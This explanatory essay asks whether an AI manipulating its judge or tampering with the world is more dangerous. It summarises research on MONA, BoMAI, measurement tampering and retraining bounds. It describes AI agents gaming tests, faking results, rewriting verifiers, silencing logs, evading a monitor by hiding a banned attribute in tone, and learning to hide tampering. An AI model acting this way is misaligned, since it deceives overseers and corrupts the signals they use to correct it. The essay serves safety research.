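# Whether manipulating the judge or tampering with the world is the more dangerous AI failure

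## What is the difference between manipulating the judge and tampering with the world?

Developers train modern AI systems partly through reinforcement learning, in which they score what a system does and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score, or reward, is nearly always a stand-in for what the developers want, since usefulness and honesty are hard to measure directly. Reward hacking happens when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses r* for the true value of an output and r̃ for its score, and defines reward hacking as what occurs when training pushes a system towards outputs that maximise r̃ while r* falls.

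An AI system can hack its reward by manipulating the judge or by tampering with the world. Judge manipulation means raising a judge's rating by misleading or exploiting the judge instead of doing better work. World tampering means raising a measured outcome by interfering with sensors, records, computer systems or other people, or by changing the world in ways nobody wanted. Researchers disagree about which is worse. Some argue that judge manipulation stays local and correctable, while world tampering can do permanent damage. Others argue that persuasion and deception at scale weaken the people, tools and institutions that notice and correct what AI systems do.

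### One job, graded two ways

Suppose an AI system is writing a new checkout page for an online shop. The page has a fault that is hard to fix. When two customers buy the last item at the same moment, both pay but only one gets a parcel.

The shop could have a reviewer read the code and the system's explanation, then rate the work before any customer uses the page. Or it could grade by results, releasing the code unread and computing a score an hour later from the error logs, the page's computing use and customer reports.

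An honest system behaves much the same either way. It tries to fix the fault, and if it fails, it admits this in the explanation and lets the logs record the failed orders. Honesty can lower its score. The reviewer may punish an admitted flaw that a vaguer explanation would have hidden, and the first hour may go badly through bad luck.

A system that manipulates the judge does well when the reviewer grades it by reading its work. It leaves the fault in place, explains confidently that simultaneous purchases are no problem, cites a test it never ran, and puts the faulty lines deep in a long file that a busy person will skim. None of this helps when the system is graded by results, because no one reads the explanation and the logs fill up with errors.

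A world-tampering system, by contrast, has an opening when the score depends on the first hour, because it can stop the page from logging failed orders or hide the complaint form until the hour is over. When a reviewer grades the code before release, silencing the log doesn't help, because the rating arrives before there is any log to silence, and a reviewer who spots the silencing code will lower the rating. But the reviewer's rating has to be stored in a file, and a system that can write to that file can give itself full marks under either rule.

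### Approval objectives and outcome objectives

Grading by reading is an example of an approval objective, under which an action counts as good if the judge rates it highly when it is proposed or seen, before its consequences are known. The idea goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose proposal appears in Arbital's *Approval directed agents* (Arbital is an online reference work covering AI alignment). He imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. For every available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if he considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

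chosen action = the a that maximises E[Hugh's rating of a]

Hugh does not have to rate anything himself, because Arthur predicts what he would say. The imagined Hugh can therefore have far more time than the real one, as well as powerful computers and a staff of assistants. Christiano says that Arthur's performance is still limited by Arthur's ability or Hugh's, whichever is lower. For example, an approval-directed chess player makes the moves that Hugh would think good after long study, which may differ from the moves that win.

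Grading by results is an example of an outcome objective, which means that an action counts as good if its measured consequences are good. Reinforcement learning ordinarily works this way. An agent chooses its behaviour to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ], where each reward depends on the state of the world at that time.

It would be a mistake to think that an approval objective ignores consequences. Hugh is supposed to prefer actions that he expects to turn out well, and the expectation does the work. Christiano's illustration is a bridge. Arthur puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives a 1 to the best action and a 0 to everything else, Arthur drives across, because crossing is probably the best action. So Hugh should give a high rating only for crossing a bridge that Arthur knows to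 be safe, or else attach a very bad rating to a wrong crossing and a small penalty to excessive caution. The judge can look as far ahead as it likes. What it can't do is wait and see. (Christiano does allow the imagined Hugh some hindsight. Once real results feed into the rating, though, the approval objective starts to turn into an outcome objective, and the incentives change with it.)

Ought, a research organisation that works on AI tools for reasoning, draws the same contrast with a business adviser. Developers could train the adviser on business returns, so that it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who evaluates them with the help of AI tools. A middle version chooses by foresight but uses an opaque predictor of long-term returns to break near-ties. Ought expects most real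 systems to fall somewhere in between, and calls the foresight end of the range supervising process. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a training method of this type called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The essay *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* treats process-based supervision and MONA as two names for the same idea.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, which needs several actions working together. A system completes a single-step hack within one judged action, such as giving a bluffing explanation in the shop. A multi-step hack might take two weeks. In the first week, the system writes weak tests for the checkout page and accepts a mediocre mark. In the second, it writes poor code that passes those tests. Under an outcome objective that adds up both weeks, the system gains more in the second week than it lost in the first. Under MONA, the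 reward for the first week's work depends only on the judge's view of that work.

If Arthur only does what Hugh would approve of, judge manipulation comes from the gap between the imagined Hugh and the shop's actual reviewer, who has only twenty minutes. Even the imagined Hugh makes mistakes. Christiano concedes that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he fails to understand them, and that an agent maximising his rating could find and take those actions. Christiano proposes making the agent's internal reasoning approval-directed too, so that Arthur takes each step of thought because Hugh would endorse it. Such an agent would have no reason to look for Hugh's errors. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build one without goal-directed behaviour emerging inside it.

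### The judge, and what counts as misleading it

A judge is whoever or whatever decides whether an AI's output is acceptable. It can be a user pressing a thumbs-up button or a paid rater, but in training it is very often a machine. Wang and colleagues describe the usual arrangements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model then scores the AI's answers. A variant replaces the people with another AI. In another arrangement, a program such as a set of unit tests or a maths checker gives the score. Unit tests are closer to a sensor than to a judge, because they run the code and record what happened.

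Machine judges have weak spots of their own. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote an agent's instructions to improve its scores from an AI judge. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords in the agent's stated reasons. The optimiser wrapped every reason in a meaningless stock preamble full of those keywords, which raised the scores without breaking any rule or touching any file. The judge was also less reliable than it first seemed. It exactly matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories its developers had tuned it on, but 51.9% of the time across all 54 repositories.

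With a human judge, it is also hard to tell manipulation from honest persuasion, since a good explanation is supposed to change the reviewer's mind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish the two by whether they engage the person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts more weight on awareness, describing manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding.

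Awareness, under the name covertness, is also one of four axes that *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies across competing definitions of manipulation. The other three are incentives, intent and harm. The paper does not settle on one definition, for three reasons. A system can have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it. Intent is hard to establish in a model whose internal representation of the world nobody can interpret. And some apparent manipulations, such as making organ donation the default on a form, may do people good.

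For judge manipulation the broad reading is the useful one. It requires neither a plan on the system's part nor any damage afterwards, only that the rating went up because the judge was wrong about the work or scored it by a feature that has nothing to do with quality. If the shop's system answers a doubt about speed with timings that the reviewer can rerun, that is persuasion. If it invents the timings, or learned in training that reviewers stop asking questions after a long and confident paragraph, that is manipulation. (A reward model has no autonomy to violate, so with machine judges the word keeps only its thinner sense of exploiting a weakness.)

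### Ways of tampering with the world

The silenced error log is a case of measurement tampering, which makes sensors or records show a good result that did not occur. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, study cases in which a system subverts several measurements at once. In one of their constructed examples, a short program describes a vault that holds a diamond and three checks that look for it, using its shine, its hardness and the vault's printed description. A rock of equal hardness then replaces the diamond, and two altered functions make the vault report the right shine and print the word "Diamond", so all three checks pass. A fourth check would help only if the system had not anticipated it.

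A system can also leave every record accurate and change the reward mechanism, the procedure that turns records into a score. In the shop, this would mean editing the script that reads the logs so that it returns full marks whatever the logs contain. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for spotting reward hacks, includes a case where a model working on a number puzzle had access to the test file and replaced the verifying function with one that always passes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes subtler routes. Developers often keep updating a reward function from human feedback, and an agent might block an update that would lower its score or supply a forged one.

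The terminology in this area is inconsistent. Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" for interference with either the reward function or its inputs, as when a self-driving car exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses "reward tampering" only for interference with the reward function and calls interference with sensors or data collection "measurement tampering".

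Neither term covers a system that falsifies nothing and gets its score from real changes that nobody wanted. Suppose the checkout page refuses all orders for items that are low in stock and turns away customers on old phones. Errors and resource use fall, and the customers who get through are pleased. The logs are accurate, but the shop is losing sales. Or suppose the page runs a careful, stripped-down version for exactly one hour. This closely resembles the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Gipiškis and colleagues mention as a precedent for gaming a performance test, because the cars did run cleanly on the test stand. Everitt and colleagues call this type of conduct gaming and leave most of it out of reward tampering, because the link between the world and the score stays intact. It still belongs under world tampering, because the damage is in the world and would remain after someone corrected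 the score.

Everitt and colleagues also define when a system has a reason to tamper. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. A shop system with permission to edit the logs meets both conditions. Without that permission, it meets only the second. A system that meets both has an incentive to tamper, but it may not act on it.

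### When the customers are the ones misled

Now suppose a customer's order fails, but the page shows "Order confirmed, thank you!" and a request for feedback. The customer sends positive feedback within the hour and learns a week later that no parcel is coming. Deceiving the customer raised the score, but is that judge manipulation?

The better label is world tampering, and specifically measurement tampering, because of the deceived customers' role. The shop collects their reports as readings, the way it collects error counts, and doesn't ask them to judge whether the code is acceptable. The false confirmation corrupts those readings. Roger and colleagues classify a similar case the same way. In one of their stories, an AI has two months to make $5 billion and instead sets out to convince the auditor that it has, using a forged bank website, a phishing email and invented transaction records.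 The auditor is human, but the auditor's findings still function as a measurement.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) counts manipulation of the supervisor as tampering too. Its example is a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games, because a hooked user has simpler preferences and gives higher ratings. On this view, an agent can influence any feedback channel, including a human mind. That is a fair description of the mechanics, but it erases the distinction that the dispute over the two dangers depends on. The false confirmation earns reward only under a rule that waits for results. If the shop had a panel of customers inspect a demonstration and rate it before release, misleading the panel would be judge manipulation, because the panel would be the judge.

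Some cases will involve both manipulating the judge and tampering with the world, wherever the line is drawn. *RH-Detect* describes a word-guessing agent that exploited its surroundings by reading the answer from a file. It then made up plausible guesses, which misled anyone reading them into thinking it had worked the puzzle out.

### What "more dangerous" means

To compare the failures at all, they need a common unit. A simple one starts from the harm a failure does each day (h) and multiplies it by the number of days until someone notices (t). To that it adds the cost of repair (r) and the value of whatever no one can repair (u), which is the irreversible harm: damage that nobody can undo at any acceptable cost once it comes to light. Then it multiplies the whole by the number of deployments that fail together (N):

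total harm = N × (h × t + r + u)

Which failure looks worse depends on which term is large, as some invented figures show. Suppose the bluffed reviewer lets through a checkout fault that costs the shop $200 a day, someone notices after 10 days, and the fix costs $3,000. The total is $5,000. Now suppose the silenced log hides the same fault for 100 days, rebuilding the order records costs $15,000, and customers worth $25,000 never come back. The total is $60,000, twelve times as much. But if the same model writes software for 1,000 shops and the same bluff works on all their reviewers, the manipulation total rises to $5 million, while the tampering total stays at $60,000 if the trick depends on one shop's logging system.

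This sum is a way of tallying harm, and nobody has tested it empirically. Its terms can affect each other. A fault that runs for longer usually takes more work to repair, and if tampering grows more ambitious as developers train away the versions they catch, as some researchers predict, then t and u rise together. Multiplying by N assumes that a thousand failures are a thousand times as bad as one, which underestimates the harm if they exhaust the people who do the repairs. The sum also measures only severity. Gipiškis and colleagues follow the usual definition of risk as probability combined with severity, so a full comparison would also have to include how often each failure happens.

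Some harms cannot be quantified. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation wrongs a person even when nothing bad comes of it, because it bypasses that person's judgement. A reviewer who was deceived into approving code that happened to work has suffered this kind of harm, but it would count as zero in the formula.

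## Why might manipulating the judge be the smaller danger?

There are two arguments that manipulating the judge is less dangerous than tampering with the world. The first is that a system rewarded for a judge's reading of its work gains nothing from what happens afterwards, so it has no reason to take over the shop's servers or block its own retraining. The second is that if each of its decisions matters only a little, people can find its bluffs and train them away before they do much harm. In the harm formula, irreversible harm (u) should stay near zero if the first argument holds, and the time to discovery (t) and the repair bill (r) should stay small if the second does.

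### Taking away the payoff from a long plan

At step i of a job, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

Rᵢ + E[γRᵢ₊₁ + γ²Rᵢ₊₂ + … + γᵐ⁻ⁱRₘ]

Here Rᵢ is the reward for the present step, m is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The bracketed terms make it worthwhile to give something up now for a larger gain later. Myopic training deletes them, so that the agent maximises only

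Rᵢ

This removes the payoff from long schemes. It also removes the payoff from useful preparation, such as writing good tests for code that comes later. MONA restores some foresight by adding an approval term:

Rᵢ + Aᵢ

Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the job, made before the results are known. The agent still learns to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

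The two-week hack in the shop can be illustrated with invented scores. Suppose weak tests earn 0.5 in the first week and thorough tests earn 0.8. In the second week, poor code that passes the weak tests earns 1.0, while honest code earns 0.6 against the thorough tests. With γ set to 1, an ordinary agent compares the two-week totals, 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 and 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and writes the weak tests. A MONA agent compares only the first week's scores, 0.5 and 0.8, so it writes the thorough tests, and the shop gets better code even though the agent's total score is lower.

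Farquhar and colleagues state this reasoning as Theorem 3.1. An agent has a control incentive over a feature of the world if it could score higher by controlling that feature directly. To find these incentives, they draw arrows from causes to effects and look for a path from the agent's action, through the feature, to a reward that counts in the agent's objective. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the present state, which affects the next state, and so on to the final reward, so the agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from now on. Under MONA, only the present reward Rᵢ and the present approval Aᵢ count towards the choice of action i, and no path leads to them through a later state. The agent therefore has a control incentive over the present state, reward and approval, but not over anything later.

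### Three small experiments

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings where a multi-step hack increases the reward. Within each setting, both methods used the same scores, but only ordinary reinforcement learning also counted rewards from later steps towards earlier ones.

In the test-writing setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote the code. A second model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but ignored whether they covered the problem. The code earned a score for the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. (The model could already program well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left training something to improve.)

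After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that required sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its code returned whatever list it received, while the MONA agent's code sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent got the higher training score, but the MONA agent did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

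The loan setting was about hidden information. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers set up the data so that an applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. The model received 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if it ignored nationality.

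The MONA agent scored about that much. The ordinary agent scored more, and the monitor penalised almost nothing it wrote. The ordinary agent had learned to describe English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, in more doubtful terms than Welsh applicants with the same finances, and then to act on the tone of its own summary. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and left everything else alone, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's barely moved. The monitor probably mattered little, because the ordinary agent still hid nationality in its tone in one experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

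The camera setting is a toy version of measurement tampering. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid that contains two boxes and a hole, with a camera pointed at the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole. The agent can score more by using a box to block the camera and then pushing both boxes in.

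Here the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera. Longer horizons made camera-blocking more common. The researchers also started one agent from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed that behavior.

These results are good evidence that the mechanism works. They are weaker evidence about realistic jobs, because the two language-model settings have only two steps each and the researchers knew in advance which hack to look for.

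### What remains within a single step

MONA does nothing to prevent the bluffing explanation in the shop. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. They give two other examples of single-step hacks. A chatbot can agree with whatever its user already believes, and a coding agent can write a program that recognises the expected test inputs and returns stored answers.

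So MONA trades multi-step hacking for single-step hacking, which is worthwhile only if single-step hacking is the easier problem. Farquhar and colleagues make what they call a pragmatic argument that it is often easier to detect and prevent. Their reasons are plausible. Over several steps there are more possible sequences to check, early actions can spoil the evaluation of later ones, and the agent can reach situations no overseer has seen before. But their experiments measured whether MONA prevents multi-step hacks, and did not compare how easily people catch each kind.

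The argument also depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately, and small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. Even a short step can fail the second condition. One command can irreversibly delete a customer database, and a misleading comment can lead a reviewer to approve it. If the damage from judge manipulation stays bounded, this is partly because someone has limited what a single approved action can do.

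Even for hacks that take several steps, MONA removes the incentive but doesn't guarantee that they won't happen. An agent can set up a hack by accident, if the first step earns approval for other reasons, and then exploit it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. They also note that habits from other parts of its training may lead a model to pursue hacks that MONA never rewarded.

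MONA can also reduce performance. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who rates moves by foresight would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, for which they thought better monitoring would be enough. Developers who want the best measured results have a reason to keep using outcome objectives, regardless of which failure is more dangerous.

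### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents an extreme version of the incentive argument. It describes a highly capable theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and every remaining step then earns zero reward. The agent chooses actions to maximise reward within the current episode only.

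An ordinary reward-maximiser with enough ability would have a reason to seize power, because power would let it set its own reward. BoMAI cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward for the episode, so gaining power outside would not increase that reward.

Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this reasoning. The reward is stored in computer memory, and the agent might trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that rewrites it. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits two models of the world equally well. Its reward could be the number the operator types or whatever the memory ends up holding. An agent that believed the second model would have a reason to care about the outside world again.

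Cohen and colleagues start the second kind of model at a disadvantage. They give each model a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model needs during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take extra cells. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells cut a model's weight by a factor of about 1,000. The researchers prove that the agent eventually settles on models in which outside events cannot affect the current episode's reward, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

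The proof assumes that tracking the outside world takes more memory. The evidence for this is thin and comes from a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, where successful agents for larger environments tended to use more memory. The proof also covers only the agent's eventual behaviour, the arguments about the period before that are informal, and no real computer could run BoMAI.

Nothing in the design stops the agent from deceiving the operator. The agent gains by being convincing, so its answer only has to look correct to the operator. Cohen and colleagues say that this "is not a dangerous failure mode", because people can tinker with the system until it works. If someone discovers that a convincing solution was faulty, a team that now understands the problem better can hear a new proposal, then use the next episode to ask for the best argument that it will fail. Each round makes the team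 harder to fool. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with failures that threaten human survival, where nobody gets a second attempt.

A misled operator can still cause harm after leaving the room. Suppose BoMAI persuasively recommends the wrong water treatment, and the operator convinces a city to adopt it. The agent gains nothing from the city's decision, but people still drink the water. Cohen and colleagues have shown that the agent has no reason to aim at harm outside the room. Their claim that deception isn't dangerous also requires that people discover the mistake while they can still reverse it.

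A critic of the proposal gave an example in which the door creates an incentive to lie. Someone asks BoMAI whether certain symptoms need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, an honest reply sends the operator out of the room and the agent earns zero for the rest of the episode, so it answers no. Cohen accepted the general point that the operator must be able to judge the task without leaving.

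The critic's larger worry was that the agent might earn the maximum reward by persuading the operator of a harmful world view, which the operator would then spread. Cohen replied that the agent has no incentive to cause that outcome. A system that gains from influencing the outside world will search for ways to do it, whereas BoMAI could cause a catastrophe only by accident. He also suggested a second operator who watches the first for signs of hypnosis and can end the episode. If that failed, people could try something else.

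The critic answered that repeated attempts add risk. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways to manipulate an operator, 2 of them catastrophic. If people abandon the design after the first manipulation, the risk is 2%. If they instead block each method as it appears and try again, and the agent works through 20 different methods, the chance that at least one was catastrophic is about 36%. The figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any plan that relies on patching, including for ordinary commercial systems.

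That exchange was about an earlier version of BoMAI. The forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* records that the published version has a completely different prior (the starting weights on models) and no longer needs an "amnesia antechamber". Neither change stops an operator from leaving with a false belief.

### How retraining limits the loss from small decisions

Tinkering is reassuring only if it works before the losses mount. Christiano argues that it can in a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much. In such a setting, people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The setting rules out any AI system that can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

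The argument uses three quantities:

- T is the number of decisions the system makes.
- ρ is the largest difference that any one decision can make to the total value achieved.
- k is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. Developers can train on everything up to decision t before the system makes decision t + k.

Christiano's goal is for the system to lose, compared with a fully aligned one, no more than an amount of order

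ρk√T

"Of order" means that the formula leaves out a constant multiplier. To derive the formula, he splits the total loss into the shortfall at each decision, measured as though the system behaved perfectly from then on. He then uses a result from the theory of online learning, which studies systems that adjust themselves after each example. Under certain conditions, such a system's total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of examples, because later mistakes become rarer or smaller.

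One of those conditions is that the training error is convex, which roughly means it is shaped like a single bowl, with no lesser dips where training could get stuck. Neural networks don't meet this condition. Christiano argues informally that a similar bound should still hold, because a training method that struggles to find the best settings would also limit the aligned system used for comparison.

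If ρ = 1, k = 10 and we ignore the constant, the loss over 10,000 decisions is 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over 1,000,000 decisions, it is 1 × 10 × 1,000 = 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. A hundred times as many decisions produce only ten times the loss. When the world changes and the system starts making new kinds of mistakes, it performs badly until retraining corrects them.

World tampering can break this argument if a single act does enormous damage, which makes ρ large, or if a system interferes with its own retraining, which makes k large. MONA's theorem helps with k, because an agent that gains nothing from later states gains nothing from blocking later retraining. An approval objective therefore makes the low-stakes assumption easier to satisfy by helping to keep k small. It does less to limit ρ, which depends on the job. A reviewer who falls for a bluff puts some orders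 at risk if the software runs a checkout page, but lives at risk if it runs a hospital's drug pumps.

(A low-stakes setting isn't necessarily a safe one, and Christiano accepts that a world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.)

### When retraining preserves the mistake

There is a more basic problem with using the bound to argue that judge manipulation is correctable. The bound assumes an accurate objective, so that training pushes the system towards decisions that are actually better, and judge manipulation corrupts that objective. Christiano is open about this assumption. He proposed the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, and did not offer the bound as a solution to it.

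Suppose that at each decision the system can produce an honest output or a misleading one worth 0.2 less. If the judge overrates the misleading output by 0.2, retraining gives the system no reason to prefer honesty, and if the error is any larger, retraining favors the misleading output. The loss is 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 over the shorter run and 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 200,000 over the longer one, where it is 20 times the loss from slow learning. It grows in proportion to T, and more data doesn't help because every new example contains the same mistake.

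The judge's error does harm only if it favours the misleading output. A judge who overrates every possible output by 0.2 does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

Correction therefore requires a signal that the AI has not corrupted. The shop has one if customers who never received their parcels can complain to someone who can trace the complaint back to the review and change its rating. But if the complaints arrive 500 decisions after the review, the delay k is in effect 510 instead of 10. Over a million decisions, the bound rises to 510,000, about half of the maximum possible loss. The shop also has to be careful how it uses the complaints, because rewarding the system directly for good results brings back the incentive to tamper with them, as Farquhar and colleagues found when they computed MONA's approval from outcomes.

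Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe a version of BoMAI whose score depends on events it does not expect to influence. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability p that it will happen. The agent scores ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. If the operator enters 90%, for example, the agent scores about −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. The agent therefore does better by making the operator's beliefs more accurate than by making the operator confidently wrong.

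The agent also has access to a log of how past events turned out. It predicts this log as a sequence that its actions cannot change, so it has no reason to plan to rig the log. The design still needs the sealed room. Cohen and colleagues warn that outside it, the agent would gain by acquiring power and replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

Another of their versions puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. They hope false arguments will be harder to sustain against a capable opponent who is looking for flaws. The operator is still the judge, and the debate is meant to make the operator harder to fool.

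### A search for the judge's mistakes

The loss in the example stayed at 0.2 per decision because the judge's error did not grow. The alignment researcher Alex Turner gives a reason to expect such errors to grow. He considers designs in which an actor proposes plans with the sole aim of getting a high evaluation from a grader. Good plans get high evaluations, but so do plans that exploit the grader's errors. A more capable actor considers more plans, so the highest-scoring plan is more likely to be one that fools the grader.

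Graders overrate the plans an actor chooses partly because of a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse, which doesn't require the actor to deceive anyone. Suppose a grader rates equally good plans with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the actor picks the highest-rated of 10 plans, the grader will have overrated it by about 1.5 on average. With 1,000 plans, the average is about 3.2. An actor that studies how the grader works can look for errors in its favor instead of relying on chance.

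Turner illustrates the point with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing what she would evaluate as working hard. The two behave alike while they are less clever than she is. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly better ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher. Much later, the child finds an argument so persuasive that she would give it the highest possible rating whatever he did at school.

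Turner thinks that giving the grader more time doesn't solve the problem. Even if enhanced humans spent 5,000 years evaluating each plan, some sequence of actions would impair their judgement and make them give it a huge score. The objection therefore applies to Christiano's imagined Hugh, even with all his computers and assistants. Turner also thinks the damage might not stay local. One of his worst cases is a plan that includes building another AI to persuade the grader.

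The objection applies to agents that aim at the grade itself. Turner explicitly excludes the ordinary use of grades in training, where a system given high marks for thorough tests might just learn to write thorough tests. Whether approval training produces the first kind of agent or the second is an empirical question that MONA's theorem leaves open, because the theorem concerns only incentives.

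A critic responding to Turner's essay argued that his alternative also suffers from the difficulty of evaluating what a capable system proposes. On this view, to give an AI the right goals directly, developers have to reward the right behaviour during training, which requires them to evaluate its plans accurately. If they can be fooled, they will instil the wrong goals. An agent with slightly wrong goals will then search for outcomes that satisfy those goals and not the developers', much as a grade-seeking agent searches for the grader's errors.

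A defender of Turner's position replied that the approaches still differ in how much developers must get right. With direct goals, developers need to instil a goal such as making diamonds, and the AI will then use its own intelligence to avoid fooling itself about diamonds. With a grader, they need to instil the goal of pleasing the grader and also build a grader that withstands everything the AI can think of. The critic was not persuaded that two sources of error are necessarily worse than one, since that depends on the size of each error. The discussion ended without agreement on which design is more promising.

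Turner's problem also applies to outcome objectives, where the danger is world tampering, because a system that searches for high sensor readings is also searching for the sensor's errors. But the objection does weaken the claim that judge manipulation gets easier to manage with practice, because a team that becomes harder to fool with each round still falls behind if the agent gets better at fooling people faster.

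The critic did find one advantage in relying on a grader, which is that developers don't have to settle every question of value in advance. If they are unsure whether diamonds or sapphires are better, the grader can give the highest rating to a plan that helps them find out. If they later decide the grader was wrong, they can change it, and the agent's behaviour changes with it. An agent with fixed goals of its own, by contrast, has a reason to protect them from revision. But developers benefit from this advantage only if they find out that the grader was wrong.

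## Why might tampering with the world end in harm that cannot be undone?

When people catch a system tampering, the obvious fix is to label the incident as bad behaviour and train against it. In a 2022 comment, Christiano argues that if people keep doing this, they may remove every failure small enough to correct and be left with those too large to correct. He was responding to an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"*. Barak and Edelman expected AI to be most useful on short jobs whose results people can grade, and thought humans would lose control only if systems with long-term goals far outperformed the rest. Christiano replied that training on short jobs could itself produce long-term goals.

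### How catching tampering can make it worse

The online shop example, with its choice between grading by reading and grading by results, follows one in Christiano's comment. He fears that the need for better performance will often push developers towards grading by results. Running an engineer's code is a very good way to evaluate it, and doing so matters more as the engineer gets better and the reviewer can follow fewer of the decisions. But as Roger and colleagues point out, developers often can't reward the result itself outside settings such as games and mathematical proofs. They then have to rely on measurements, such as the shop's logs and customer reports.

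Training on those measurements favours systems that write good code, but also systems that edit the logs, destroy complaints or manipulate customers. Christiano allows that good enough security might block all of these routes, so that only good code would score well. But the shop would then be in a permanent contest with its own system, as would every other business using such systems. If many systems tampered at once, people would also find it harder to use some of them to check the others.

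Suppose the security fails and the shop discovers the tampering a month later, because customers call or never come back. It labels the incidents as bad and retrains the system on them. The system can avoid the new penalty by no longer tampering, or by tampering only in ways that nobody discovers within a month. Both earn the same score. If the system learns the second, the shop has accidentally trained it to pursue a goal that depends on what people find out over the next month, even though its job lasts an hour. If the shop checks after a year instead, the same process can produce a goal that extends a year ahead.

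Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples instead of the general rule. People want a system that does nothing bad, but they train it on whether they eventually noticed something bad. He adds that the same selection could happen without retraining. If 95% of systems have short-term goals and take every quick opportunity to tamper, while 5% have long-term goals and behave well for now, people will keep the 5%.

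Some invented figures show how incidents can disappear while the harm grows. Suppose that out of 100 shop systems, 80 tamper crudely and cost $5,000 each before someone catches them, 15 are honest, and 5 hide their tampering so well that they eventually cost $1 million each. The total is $5.4 million. If the shops replace the crude systems with copies of the other 20 in the same proportions, they will have 75 honest systems and 25 that hide their tampering. Nobody reports an incident for a long time, and the total rises to $25 million. If retraining had instead made all 80 crude systems honest, the total would have fallen to $5 million. The argument therefore depends on whether systems learn to be honest or to hide their tampering, and the shops can't tell which from the incident count.

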